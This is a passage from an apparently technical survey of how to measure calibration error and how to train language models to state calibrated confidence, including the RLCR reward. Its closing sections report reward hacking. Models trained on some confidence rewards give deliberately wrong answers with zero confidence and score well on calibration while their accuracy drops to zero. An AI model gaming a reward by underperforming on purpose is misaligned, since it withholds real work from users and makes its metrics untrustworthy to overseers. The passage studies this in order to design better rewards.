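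Assuming that c(q) is continuous is not enough. According to *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025), earlier work had shown that a continuous curve can still rise and fall too often for any sample to reveal. The smoothness that Futami and Fujisawa assume is sufficient because it limits how steep the curve can be. Ciosek and colleagues use a weaker condition, bounded variation, which limits the total distance the curve travels up and down. A curve that crosses between 0 and 1 a million times travels a distance of a million, while one that only rises from 0 to 1 travels at most 1, however steep it is in places. The limit of 1 therefore holds for any classifier whose higher scores always mean a higher chance of the event.

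Under this assumption, the method fits a step function to one part of the data, with a penalty for every jump, and measures the function's distance from the forecasts on another part. It then adds margins for fitting error and chance to get an upper limit on the true ECE. No finite sample can verify the assumption.

Their second method changes the classifier instead, by adding a small random amount, typically around 0.016, to every forecast. A forecast of 0.512 might then come from a case that the classifier had given 0.50 or 0.52, so the actual frequency at 0.512 is an average over many cases with similar original forecasts, and the curve must be smooth. In the second world, the noise would mix events that always happen with events that never do, making the altered forecasts nearly calibrated. The guarantee covers only the altered forecasts. On three tasks (film reviews, spam and CIFAR pictures),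 the noise hardly affected how well the classifier separated the two classes.

Both methods require a lot of data. Getting an upper limit within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true value took about ten million cases. In simulations with four different curves, the ordinary binned ECE did about as well as the guaranteed methods on three. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data there was. With real data, there is no way to tell which kind of curve applies.

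### Measuring the error by correcting it

Another way to estimate the ECE is to recalibrate the forecasts and measure how much their Brier score improves. Lowering the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 20% to 5.5% would have improved the Brier score on those days by 0.145², the square of the gap. In general, the squared ECE is the improvement from the best possible recalibration. The best recalibration is unknown, but any other improves the score by less, so the improvement from one fitted on past data is on average a lower limit on the squared ECE. The improvement has to be measured on data not used in the fit, because testing a recalibration on the cases used to fit it always overstates the improvement.

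The ordinary ECE is not an improvement in any fixed proper scoring rule, so this did not work for it until recently. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, solved the problem with a score that depends on the forecast. If the recalibration raises a forecast, the case scores y − q. If it lowers the forecast, the case scores q − y. For a given q, the average score is then c(q) − q or q − c(q), which equals |c(q) − q| if the recalibration moved the forecast in the right direction and −|c(q) − q| if it did not. For the 20% forecasts, any recalibration that lowers them scores 0.2 on a dry day and −0.8 on a wet one. The average is

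0.945 × 0.2 − 0.055 × 0.8 = 0.145,

which is exactly the gap. The size of the change does not matter, so a crude recalibration can be good enough for the ECE. For the squared ECE, the recalibrated forecast has to be close to c(q) itself.

The estimator, V-ECE, fits its recalibration on four-fifths of the cases, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats this until it has scored all of them. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the average score is zero whichever way the recalibration moves the forecasts, so there is no upward bias from chance gaps. (Reporting negative results as zero, as Berta and colleagues do, brings back a little of it.)

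They compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on 176 classifiers for yes-or-no questions. So that the right answer was known, they fitted another model to each classifier's real forecasts and outcomes, treated its curve as the truth and drew new outcomes from it. The median true ECE was 0.012. Most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the true value in 69 to 98% of the simulated datasets, while V-ECE and its variants did so in 13 to 34%. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true ECE, but for the squared version it was only 37% of the true value.

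V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for the squared ECE. For the ordinary ECE, a variant with a simpler recalibration was slightly more accurate, and V-ECE was statistically tied with a plain binned ECE that used 15 equal-count bins. The binned estimators were also better at ranking the eight models for each dataset by their ECE. So for a single yes-or-no forecast, the main advantage of V-ECE is that we know the likely direction of its error. With more than two classes, where binning works poorly, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators tested.

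### The smallest unit is a pair

Suppose that two cases have the same forecast q, and that their outcomes, y and y′, are independent. The average of y − q is c(q) − q, and so is the average of y′ − q. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[ (y − q)(y′ − q) ] = (c(q) − q)².

The squared ECE is the average of (c(q) − q)² over all the forecasts, where c(q) is how often the event happens when the forecast is q. It can't be estimated from single cases, because the average of (y − q)² also includes the uncertainty of the event. With a forecast of 0.5, (y − q)² is 0.25 whether it rains or not. It can be estimated from pairs of independent cases with the same forecast, by averaging the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q). For two forecasts of 0.5, the product is 0.25 if the outcomes agree and −0.25 if they differ. If c(0.5) is 0.5, the outcomes agree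 half the time and the average is 0. If c(0.5) is 0 or 1, they always agree and the average is 0.25.

This is also the difference between the two worlds in the impossibility proof. Two cases with the same forecast have the same outcome only half the time in the first world, but always in the second. If no forecast repeats, there are no such pairs to compare.

The correction for chance turns out to be an average over pairs as well. The invented forecaster said 90% on ten days, and it rained on seven of them. These ten days form 45 pairs:

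| Pair | Number of pairs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both wet | 21 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| One wet, one dry | 21 | 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 |
| Both dry | 3 | (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81 |

The average product is (0.21 − 1.89 + 2.43)/45 = 0.0167, the same as the corrected squared gap. The uncorrected estimate is too high because it also includes each day's error multiplied by itself.

When forecasts do not repeat, Chatterjee and Barber pair cases with neighbouring forecasts, so they don't have to choose a number of bins. To compute their measure, rankECE, they sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error y − q by the next case's error, add up the products and divide by n. With 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, neighbours differ by only about 0.001, so the forecasts in each pair are nearly equal.

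On average, rankECE lies between 0 and the true squared ECE. With at least four cases, this average is 0 only if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. It is below the true squared ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap c(q) − q rises and falls. In one example, the gap alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 for 100 full cycles, so the squared ECE is 0.04. With ten bins, the positive and negative gaps nearly cancel within each bin, and the binned version is at most 0.004 even with unlimited data. With 10,000 cases, rankECE is on average at least 0.032. If the gap changes sign over distances shorter than the spacing between cases, rankECE misses it too, as the impossibility result implies.

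RankECE was on average closer to the true squared ECE than binned estimates were, both in simulations with several curves and with four language classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. For the reviews, the "true" value was itself a corrected binned estimate, based on 50,000 reviews.

These comparisons show averages over 100 repetitions, and a single rankECE estimate can be far from the average. For a calibrated forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, the formula that Chatterjee and Barber derive implies a standard deviation of about 0.0058. The corrected estimate with ten bins has a standard deviation of about 0.0008, because it averages all 49,500 pairs within the bins, while rankECE uses 999 pairs of neighbours. Wider bins provide more pairs, but the paired forecasts are less alike. For a forecaster whose errors change slowly along the scale, the corrected estimate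 with a few bins is better, and rankECE is useful as a check for errors that those bins would hide.

### How to report an ECE

A binned ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases, the number of bins and whether the bins have equal widths or equal counts. Two ECEs are comparable only if all of these are the same. Even then, the comparison favours the forecaster whose forecasts are closer to 0 and 1, because chance produces smaller gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies there.

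The most useful number to report alongside an ECE is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have got. One can estimate it by keeping the actual forecasts, drawing an artificial outcome for each with its forecast probability q, calculating the ECE in the same way, and repeating this many times. Roelofs and colleagues did this for 200 answers with confidences typical of a CIFAR-10 network, and the usual ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. If the real ECE lies within the range of the artificial ones, the data do not show miscalibration.

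Guo and colleagues reported that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.60% to 0.83% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network of the same accuracy could have an average ECE of up to about 0.75% by chance alone, depending on how its confidences are spread. The original 4.60% is far larger than chance could explain, but the 0.83% is weak evidence that any calibration error remained.

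Equal-count bins are the better default, and calculating the ECE with several numbers of bins, such as 10, 20 and 50, is useful. If the ECE rises with the number of bins about as fast as it does for the artificial outcomes, the increase is probably due to chance. If it rises faster, errors were probably cancelling in the wider bins. There is no good reason to leave the correction out of the squared ECE. V-ECE is a sensible second estimate of the ordinary ECE, since it tends to be too low where the binned estimate is too high.

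Anyone who needs a guarantee, for example before using a classifier's probabilities in a hospital, should round the forecasts to a limited set of values before testing them. This loses a little sharpness, but each value comes up many times, so the observed frequency of the event at that value approaches the actual one without any assumption about the curve between values.

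## A tiny change in the forecasts that moves the ECE from zero to one half

The previous section treated the true ECE as the right answer and asked how well a sample can estimate it. But the true ECE has a defect of its own, which more data would not remove. Take Dawid's town, where it rains every other day, and the man who says 50% every evening and so has an ECE of 0. Suppose that he now gets a faint but reliable hint, and says 50.1% before each wet day and 49.9% before each dry one. Rain follows every forecast of 50.1% and no forecast of 49.9%, so c(0.501) is 1 and c(0.499) is 0, and

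ECE = ½ × |1 − 0.501| + ½ × |0 − 0.499| = 0.499.

Yet the forecasts improved slightly, because each one moved towards the actual outcome. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.249, and it went from being entirely refinement score before the hint to entirely calibration score afterwards.

If the forecaster moves his forecasts by a small ε, the ECE is 0.5 − ε. This approaches one half as ε shrinks, but the ECE is 0 when ε is exactly 0, so it is discontinuous. Gopalan and Hu object that a change from 60% to 59.999% should not drastically change a measure of calibration, especially as computers often discard such digits. A developer who finds a large ECE cannot tell from the number alone whether the forecasts are badly wrong or very close to calibrated ones.

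Binning does not fix this problem. With 15 bins of equal width, as Guo and colleagues used for image classifiers, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533. It contains both forecasts, so their errors cancel and the binned ECE is 0. With 10 bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.499. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 such cases with forecasts only about 0.0001 either side of 0.5. As they increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, the binned ECE alternated between about 0 for odd numbers and about one half for even numbers.

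### Why the ECE jumps

The ECE groups together days that have the same forecast and averages their errors. When every forecast is 50%, the wet and dry days are in one group and their errors cancel. The hint splits them into two groups, because the formula separates 0.499 from 0.501 just as it would any two different numbers.

Let p be the chance of the event in a particular case, given everything on record about that case, and let q be the forecast. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the ECE is continuous at a set of forecasts if and only if it equals the average of |p − q| over all cases. In the town, p is always 1 or 0, so forecasting 50% every day makes this average 0.5. The ECE of those forecasts is 0, and a tiny change can raise it to 0.5. They also proved that a sufficiently small change in a given set of forecasts can raise the ECE abruptly but never lower it abruptly, because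 it can split a group of equal forecasts and expose errors that had cancelled within the group, but it cannot make different forecasts equal.

If there are finitely many kinds of case, a jump requires two of them to have exactly the same forecast, which rarely happens when a classifier has continuous outputs. With infinitely many kinds of case, a jump can happen without ties. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and her records contain enough information to determine whether it will rain. She rounds each forecast to four decimals, choosing an odd last digit before a wet day and an even one before a dry day. No forecast moves by more than 0.0001, but the last digit now shows whether it will rain. Every c(q) becomes 0 or 1, and the ECE rises from 0 to the average of 2q(1 − q), which is one third.

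### Distance to calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran, in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed measuring how far the forecasts are from the nearest calibrated ones:

distance = min E|g − q|, over all calibrated forecasts g.

Saying 50% every day is calibrated and differs from the hinted forecasts by 0.001 each day, so the distance is at most 0.001. In general, the distance is never larger than the ECE, because replacing each forecast q with c(q) gives calibrated forecasts whose average distance from the originals equals the ECE.

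The distance depends on more than forecasts and outcomes, however. Consider Foster and Hart's forecaster who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. If his instruments can only distinguish two kinds of evening, every wet day must get the same number. The calibrated choices are then 50% throughout, or 100% and 0%, and both are 0.25 away. If his records tell individual days apart, he can get closer. He gives 25% to a quarter of the wet days and 75% to a quarter of the dry ones, and leaves the rest alone. Rain then follows three-quarters of the 75% forecasts and a quarter of the 25% forecasts, so he is calibrated. A quarter of his forecasts moved by 0.5, so the distance is 0.125. (These calibrated forecasts are much worse than his old ones. Their Brier score is 0.1875, against 0.0625.)

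Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes cannot tell which situation holds. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) therefore describes the distance as not identifiable from such data, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues write in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) that no finite number of samples is enough to estimate it. The practical solution is to use the smallest distance compatible with the forecasts and outcomes, which here is 0.125. Researchers call this the lower distance to calibration and can estimate it from a sample.

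### Smooth calibration error

Another way to remove the jump starts from the score behind V-ECE, which multiplies each error y − q by 1 or −1. More generally, we can give each forecast value q a weight w(q) between −1 and 1. If the weights are otherwise unrestricted, the largest possible average of w(q)(y − q) is the ECE.

The smooth calibration error restricts the auditor. His weights may differ by no more than the forecasts do:

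smooth calibration error = max E[w(q)(y − q)], with |w(q) − w(q′)| ≤ |q − q′|.

For the hinted forecasts, the unrestricted auditor would use a weight of 1 at 0.501 and −1 at 0.499. The restricted one can make the weights differ by only 0.002, so he gets at most

½ × 0.499 × 0.002 = 0.0005,

or about half the size of the change. If the forecasts move by d on average, this measure can change by at most 2d. One d comes from the change in the error y − q, and the other from the change in the weight. The smooth calibration error also always lies between half the lower distance and twice that distance, so it is a practical way of estimating the distance to within a constant factor.

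### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, wanted a continuous measure that, like the binned ECE, goes with a reliability diagram. They spread each error y − q over neighbouring forecast values with a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that nothing falls outside the scale. Errors of opposite sign cancel where the curves overlap, and the measure adds up what remains:

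smECE(σ) = ∫ | E[ K(t, q)(y − q) ] | dt,

where K(t, q) is the height at t of the bell curve centred on q. A wider curve cancels more, so the value falls as σ grows. SmoothECE is the value at which smECE(σ) equals σ, which spares the user from choosing a width. For the hinted forecasts, this happens at σ = 0.02. At that width 96% of the two bell curves overlap, and the remaining 4% of an error of 0.499 is 0.02.

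Błasiok and Nakkiran smooth the errors rather than the forecasts because adding random noise to the forecasts can itself create miscalibration. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a calibrated forecast of 50%, the noisy forecasts are off by about 0.08 on average. Smoothing the errors gives a calibrated forecaster a calibration error of exactly 0. They also say that forecasters who use only a few values, such as the Finnish forecasters who give the chance of rain in multiples of 10%, do not need the method.

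Here are the measures for three forecasters in the same town:

| Forecasts before wet and dry days | 50%, 50% | 50.1%, 49.9% | 75%, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| Lower distance to calibration | 0 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0625 |
| SmoothECE | 0 | 0.020 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.0625 |

The second forecaster is twice as badly calibrated as the third according to the ECE, but much better calibrated according to each of the continuous measures.

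### A defence of the ECE

Chidambaram and colleagues accept the counterexample but argue that noise in the data and in model training prevents such cases in practice. To test this, they defined another continuous measure, the logit-smoothed ECE, which adds random noise to the log-odds of each forecast and then takes the ECE of the noisy forecasts. In the simulated counterexample, it stayed close to zero while the binned ECE jumped.

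They then compared the measures on real classifiers, using three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a range of architectures on ImageNet, with 1 to 100 bins. The binned ECE hardly changed with the number of bins and nearly matched both the logit-smoothed ECE and SmoothECE. On CIFAR, the measures also agreed on which network was best calibrated.

Such agreement is to be expected from overconfident networks. Suppose every forecast is too high. The ECE is then the average forecast minus the base rate. Any calibrated forecasts average to the base rate, so they are at least that far away, and the distance to calibration equals the ECE. The smooth calibration error also equals the ECE, because the auditor can use the same weight everywhere, and so does SmoothECE, because there are no errors of opposite sign to cancel. The measures can differ only if some forecasts are too high and others too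 low, and they differ greatly only if such forecasts lie close together.

The experiments support using the binned ECE to compare ordinary networks. They are weaker evidence that neighbouring errors never cancel in real classifiers, because all three measures combine the errors of neighbouring forecasts and would all miss errors that cancel.

### What a misleading hint does to a listener

Another drawback of a continuous measure is that it can be close to zero even when trusting the forecasts leads to bad decisions. Suppose the man's hint is misleading, and he says 49.9% before wet days and 50.1% before dry ones. A listener loses 0.5 whenever he carries an umbrella on a dry day or gets wet without one, so he carries it when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. He now carries it on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one, and he loses 0.5 a day. He would lose 0.25 a day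 on average if he always carried it, and nothing if he noticed the pattern and acted on it. The distance to calibration is still only 0.001 and the smooth calibration error is 0.0005, while the ECE is 0.501.

This adapts an example from Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* They want a measure of miscalibration to be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees that people lose little by trusting the forecasts.

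The ECE is actionable. Suppose a listener carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least τ, and loses τ if he carries it on a dry day and 1 − τ if he gets wet. By the same calculation as in the first umbrella example, the average losses of his two choices on days with the forecast q differ by |c(q) − τ|. If he trusts q, he chooses wrongly only when τ lies between q and c(q), and then |c(q) − τ| is at most |c(q) − q|. Trusting the forecasts therefore adds at most the ECE to his average loss over all days.

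But this loss is measured against the best possible use of the same forecasts. No listener is worse off when the forecasts change from 50% to 50.1% and 49.9%. Listeners with thresholds below 49.9% or above 50.1% act as before, and those with thresholds in between now make the right choice every day. The ECE still rises, because the forecasts now contain information that most listeners don't use.

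Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed measuring this loss directly with the calibration decision loss, the most anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. If a forecaster always says 50% and it rains on 51% of days, the ECE is 0.01 and the decision loss is 0.02. If the forecasts are spread evenly and each is 0.01 too high, the ECE is again 0.01 but the decision loss is only about 0.0001, because any one decision threshold falls between the forecast and the actual frequency of rain on just 1% of days.

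The ECE is not testable in general, by the impossibility result in the previous section. The calibration decision loss has the same problem because it is never smaller than the square of the ECE.

### Cutoff calibration

Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise based on the way people use forecasts. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but she does need to know whether it is above the level that calls for treatment. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest total error over any interval of forecasts:

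cutoff error = max | E[(y − q) × 1(q in I)] |, over all intervals I,

where 1(q in I) is 1 if the forecast lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. For the misleading hint, the interval from 0.5 to 1 contains only dry days, each with an error of −0.501. They are half of all days, so the cutoff error is 0.2505, and the measure detects the problem that the distance missed.

A small cutoff error guarantees less than a small ECE does. It limits how much the listener could have gained from a monotone reinterpretation of the forecasts, in which a higher forecast never counts as a lower chance. His loss exceeds that of the best such reinterpretation by at most twice the cutoff error. Rossellini and colleagues consider this the sensible comparison, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. In the earlier example where the gap c(q) − q alternates between 0.2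 and −0.2 for 100 cycles, each stretch of one sign holds 0.5% of the forecasts, so the cutoff error is only 0.001 although the ECE is 0.2. To exploit those errors, a listener would have to alternate between raising and lowering the forecasts across 200 stretches of the scale.

In 100 simulations with a threshold of 35%, Rossellini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases whose true curve was often bent. The listener's losses were small when the ECE or the cutoff error was small, but the distance to calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with those losses.

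The cutoff error is testable, but the guarantee is loose. With 95% probability, the estimate from n cases is within about 22/√n of the true value, so a margin of 0.1 requires about 50,000 cases. The estimate should typically be much closer than that. Isotonic regression brings the cutoff error towards zero as the data grow, whatever the shape of the true curve. Logistic recalibration does not always do so, because the true curve may not have the shape it assumes.

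In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked more generally which reinterpretations a testable measure can allow. If a measure allows all of them, no finite sample is enough to test it. The same is true if it allows all reinterpretations that change smoothly with the forecast, because a smooth curve can cross 0.5 any number of times, and a listener with a threshold of 50% would change their action at each crossing. A measure is testable if it allows only monotone reinterpretations, or only those that would have any listener act on at most a fixed number of separate ranges of forecasts, for example from 20% to 50% and again above 80%.

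### Rounding the forecast before using it

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can be both fully testable and fully actionable if listeners act on the exact forecast. In their example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast occurs only once in any sample, so a listener could in hindsight have replaced every forecast with the outcome. An actionable measure must therefore be at least 1/9 however large the sample, but a testable measure should approach zero as the sample grows.

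Another approach changes what the listener does rather than limiting the reinterpretations. He randomly rounds the forecast up or down to a multiple of 1/m before acting on it, with probabilities that keep the average rounded value equal to the original forecast. With m = 32, a forecast of 49.9% becomes 50% with probability 0.968 and 46.9% otherwise.

Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), applies the same rounding. Let π_j be the share of forecasts that round to j/m, and let c_j be how often the event happens after them. For each m,

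SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j (c_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j > i} π_j (i/m − c_j)₊ ],

where the plus sign replaces negative numbers by 0. The first sum collects the cases where the rounded forecast is below a threshold and the frequency above it, and the second sum collects the opposite cases. SCDL takes m from 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the one that makes the larger of SCDL_m and 1/m as small as possible. This larger number is the result. For the misleading hint, SCDL_32 is 0.0155 and 1/32 is 0.0313, while SCDL_64 is already 0.0315, so SCDL is 0.0313. A listener who rounds to multiples of 1/32 is then certain to lose no more than four times this, or 0.125, by trusting the rounded forecasts.

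The listener with the 50% threshold does far better than that. He now sees 50% on most days and carries his umbrella. On dry days he always carries it, and on wet days he leaves it at home only 3.2% of the time. His average loss is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.032 × 0.5 = 0.258,

compared with 0.5 if he acts on the exact forecasts and 0.25 if the forecaster says 50% every day.

The table shows how the measures compare. The last column gives the rate at which the estimate for a calibrated forecaster approaches zero, leaving out constant factors:

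| Measure | Whose loss a small value limits | Error with n cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Anyone who trusts the exact forecast | Does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | Nobody | 1/√n |
| Its square root | Anyone who first rounds or adds noise | 1/n^(1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone, against monotone reinterpretations only | 1/√n |
| Binned ECE and SmoothECE | Anyone who first rounds or adds noise | 1/n^(1/3) |
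| SCDL | Anyone who first rounds | (log n)/√n |

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can shrink faster than 1/√n, so SCDL is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. SCDL is also continuous, and it had the smallest estimation variance in most settings of their experiments. When the best reinterpretation of the forecasts was not monotone, SCDL still tracked the listeners' losses, but the cutoff error stopped tracking them. The binned ECE in the table is twice the ordinary one, and its number of bins has to grow with the cube root of n. A developer who reports it with a fixed 15 bins can still offer listeners the same protection if the listeners round the forecasts to the same 15 values before acting.

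## Language models trained to state their confidence, one answer at a time

The measures so far apply to existing forecasts. Training a forecaster to be calibrated adds a difficulty, because the usual method gives feedback on each forecast separately. A language model, a program that produces text, can answer a question and state how likely its answer is to be right. As with the image classifiers, this confidence is the forecast q, and y is 1 if the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

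For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's stated confidence, so it does not correct overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward measures accuracy and is not a proper score, and expects models trained on it to be overconfident. To train the confidence as well, developers need a score that can be computed from one forecast and its outcome.

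### Why the ECE cannot be the reward

No score s(q, y) for single answers has an average equal to the ECE on every set of answers. If one did, it would equal the ECE on a set of just one answer. For a single answer with a confidence of 0.5, the observed frequency is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap is 0.5 either way, so s(0.5, 1) and s(0.5, 0) must both be 0.5. Now take one right answer and one wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0.5. Half of them are right, so the ECE of the pair is 0, but the average of their scores is 0.5.

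Unlimited data does not help. If a share c of the answers with confidence q are right, their average score is

c × s(q, 1) + (1 − c) × s(q, 0).

Plotted against c, this is a straight line, while the gap |c − q| is a V with its lowest point at c = q. The squared gap is a curve, so no score averages to the squared ECE either. The Brier score gets round this by adding a second term. Its average is

(c − q)² + c(1 − c) = c − 2cq + q²,

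where the c² terms cancel and leave a straight line. The added term is the refinement score, so a score that works on single answers has to measure something besides calibration. The score behind V-ECE looks like an exception, since it scores single cases and averages to |c − q|. But it needs to know whether q is too high or too low, and that information comes from other cases.

If we calculate the ECE for each answer anyway, every bin holds one case and the ECE becomes |q − y|. The first section showed that this penalty favours exaggeration. Here are the average penalties for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right:

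| Stated confidence | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

For a single answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) is |q − y|, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, this error averages p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q rises when p is above one half and rises with q when p is below. A model trained to minimize it would therefore learn to give only confidences of 0 and 1. Squaring the error gives (q − y)², the Brier score, which is proper.

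### The reward in RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the reward for right answers with the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, and its reward is

y − (q − y)².

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

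p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is therefore highest when q = p. This maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for a single answer is highest at a confidence of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, even when the model's honest confidence is 0.7. A confidence of 0.7 earns 0.91 for a right answer, where 1 would earn 1, and −0.49 for a wrong one, where 0 would earn 0. Over many answers, 0.7 earns the most if 70% of them are right. With seven right out of ten, a confidence of 0.7 on each earns 4.9 in total, compared with 4.8 for 0.6 and 4.0 for 1.

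*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this reward to the decisions of people who use the answers. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. A user whose threshold is above q does nothing and gains nothing. Adding up the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

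∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2.

Twice this is 2qy − q², which equals the RLCR reward because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. So the reward is twice the average benefit to users across all possible thresholds.

### Why the penalty has to be bounded

If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. The 1 for a right answer has to make right answers score higher than wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.

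Damani and colleagues worked out how large this bonus must be. Let it be λ, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer. If the confidence is always honest, the average reward rises with p at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is enough. With a bonus of 1 and the log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. A real attempt scores better on average only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

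They tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Trained with the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log version, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, with an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0.00. The log version did not do this on ordinary questions, where its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version.

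### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model. It wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. To create real uncertainty, Damani and colleagues removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the models on 1,000 held-out HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other collections, including mathematics, science and general knowledge:

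| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy on other collections | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

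The model rewarded only for right answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, exactly what they would have been if it had given every answer a confidence of 1. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and reduced the ECE to 0.03. With 1,000 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average binned ECE of about that size by chance, so the test could hardly have shown better calibration.

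The reward made more difference to calibration than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. When the model rewarded only for right answers was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A second version was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for training that rewarded only right answers, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

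The gains were smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the ECE was still 0.21. A model can also look well calibrated on a collection of questions by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, and the model rewarded only for right answers gave confidences of 85% to 100% on everything. It therefore looked well calibrated, even though its confidences did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

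### Rewards that a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared many rewards in July 2026 on small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They allowed any reward for right answers and any reward for wrong ones, as long as both depended only on the confidence. They call a reward hackable if a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Here are some results for Qwen 2.5 (3B) on their own version of the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs:

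| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.0% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 41.7% | 0.204 | 0.064 |
| 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 28.6% | 0.119 | 0.041 |
| 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 9.5% | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.005 |

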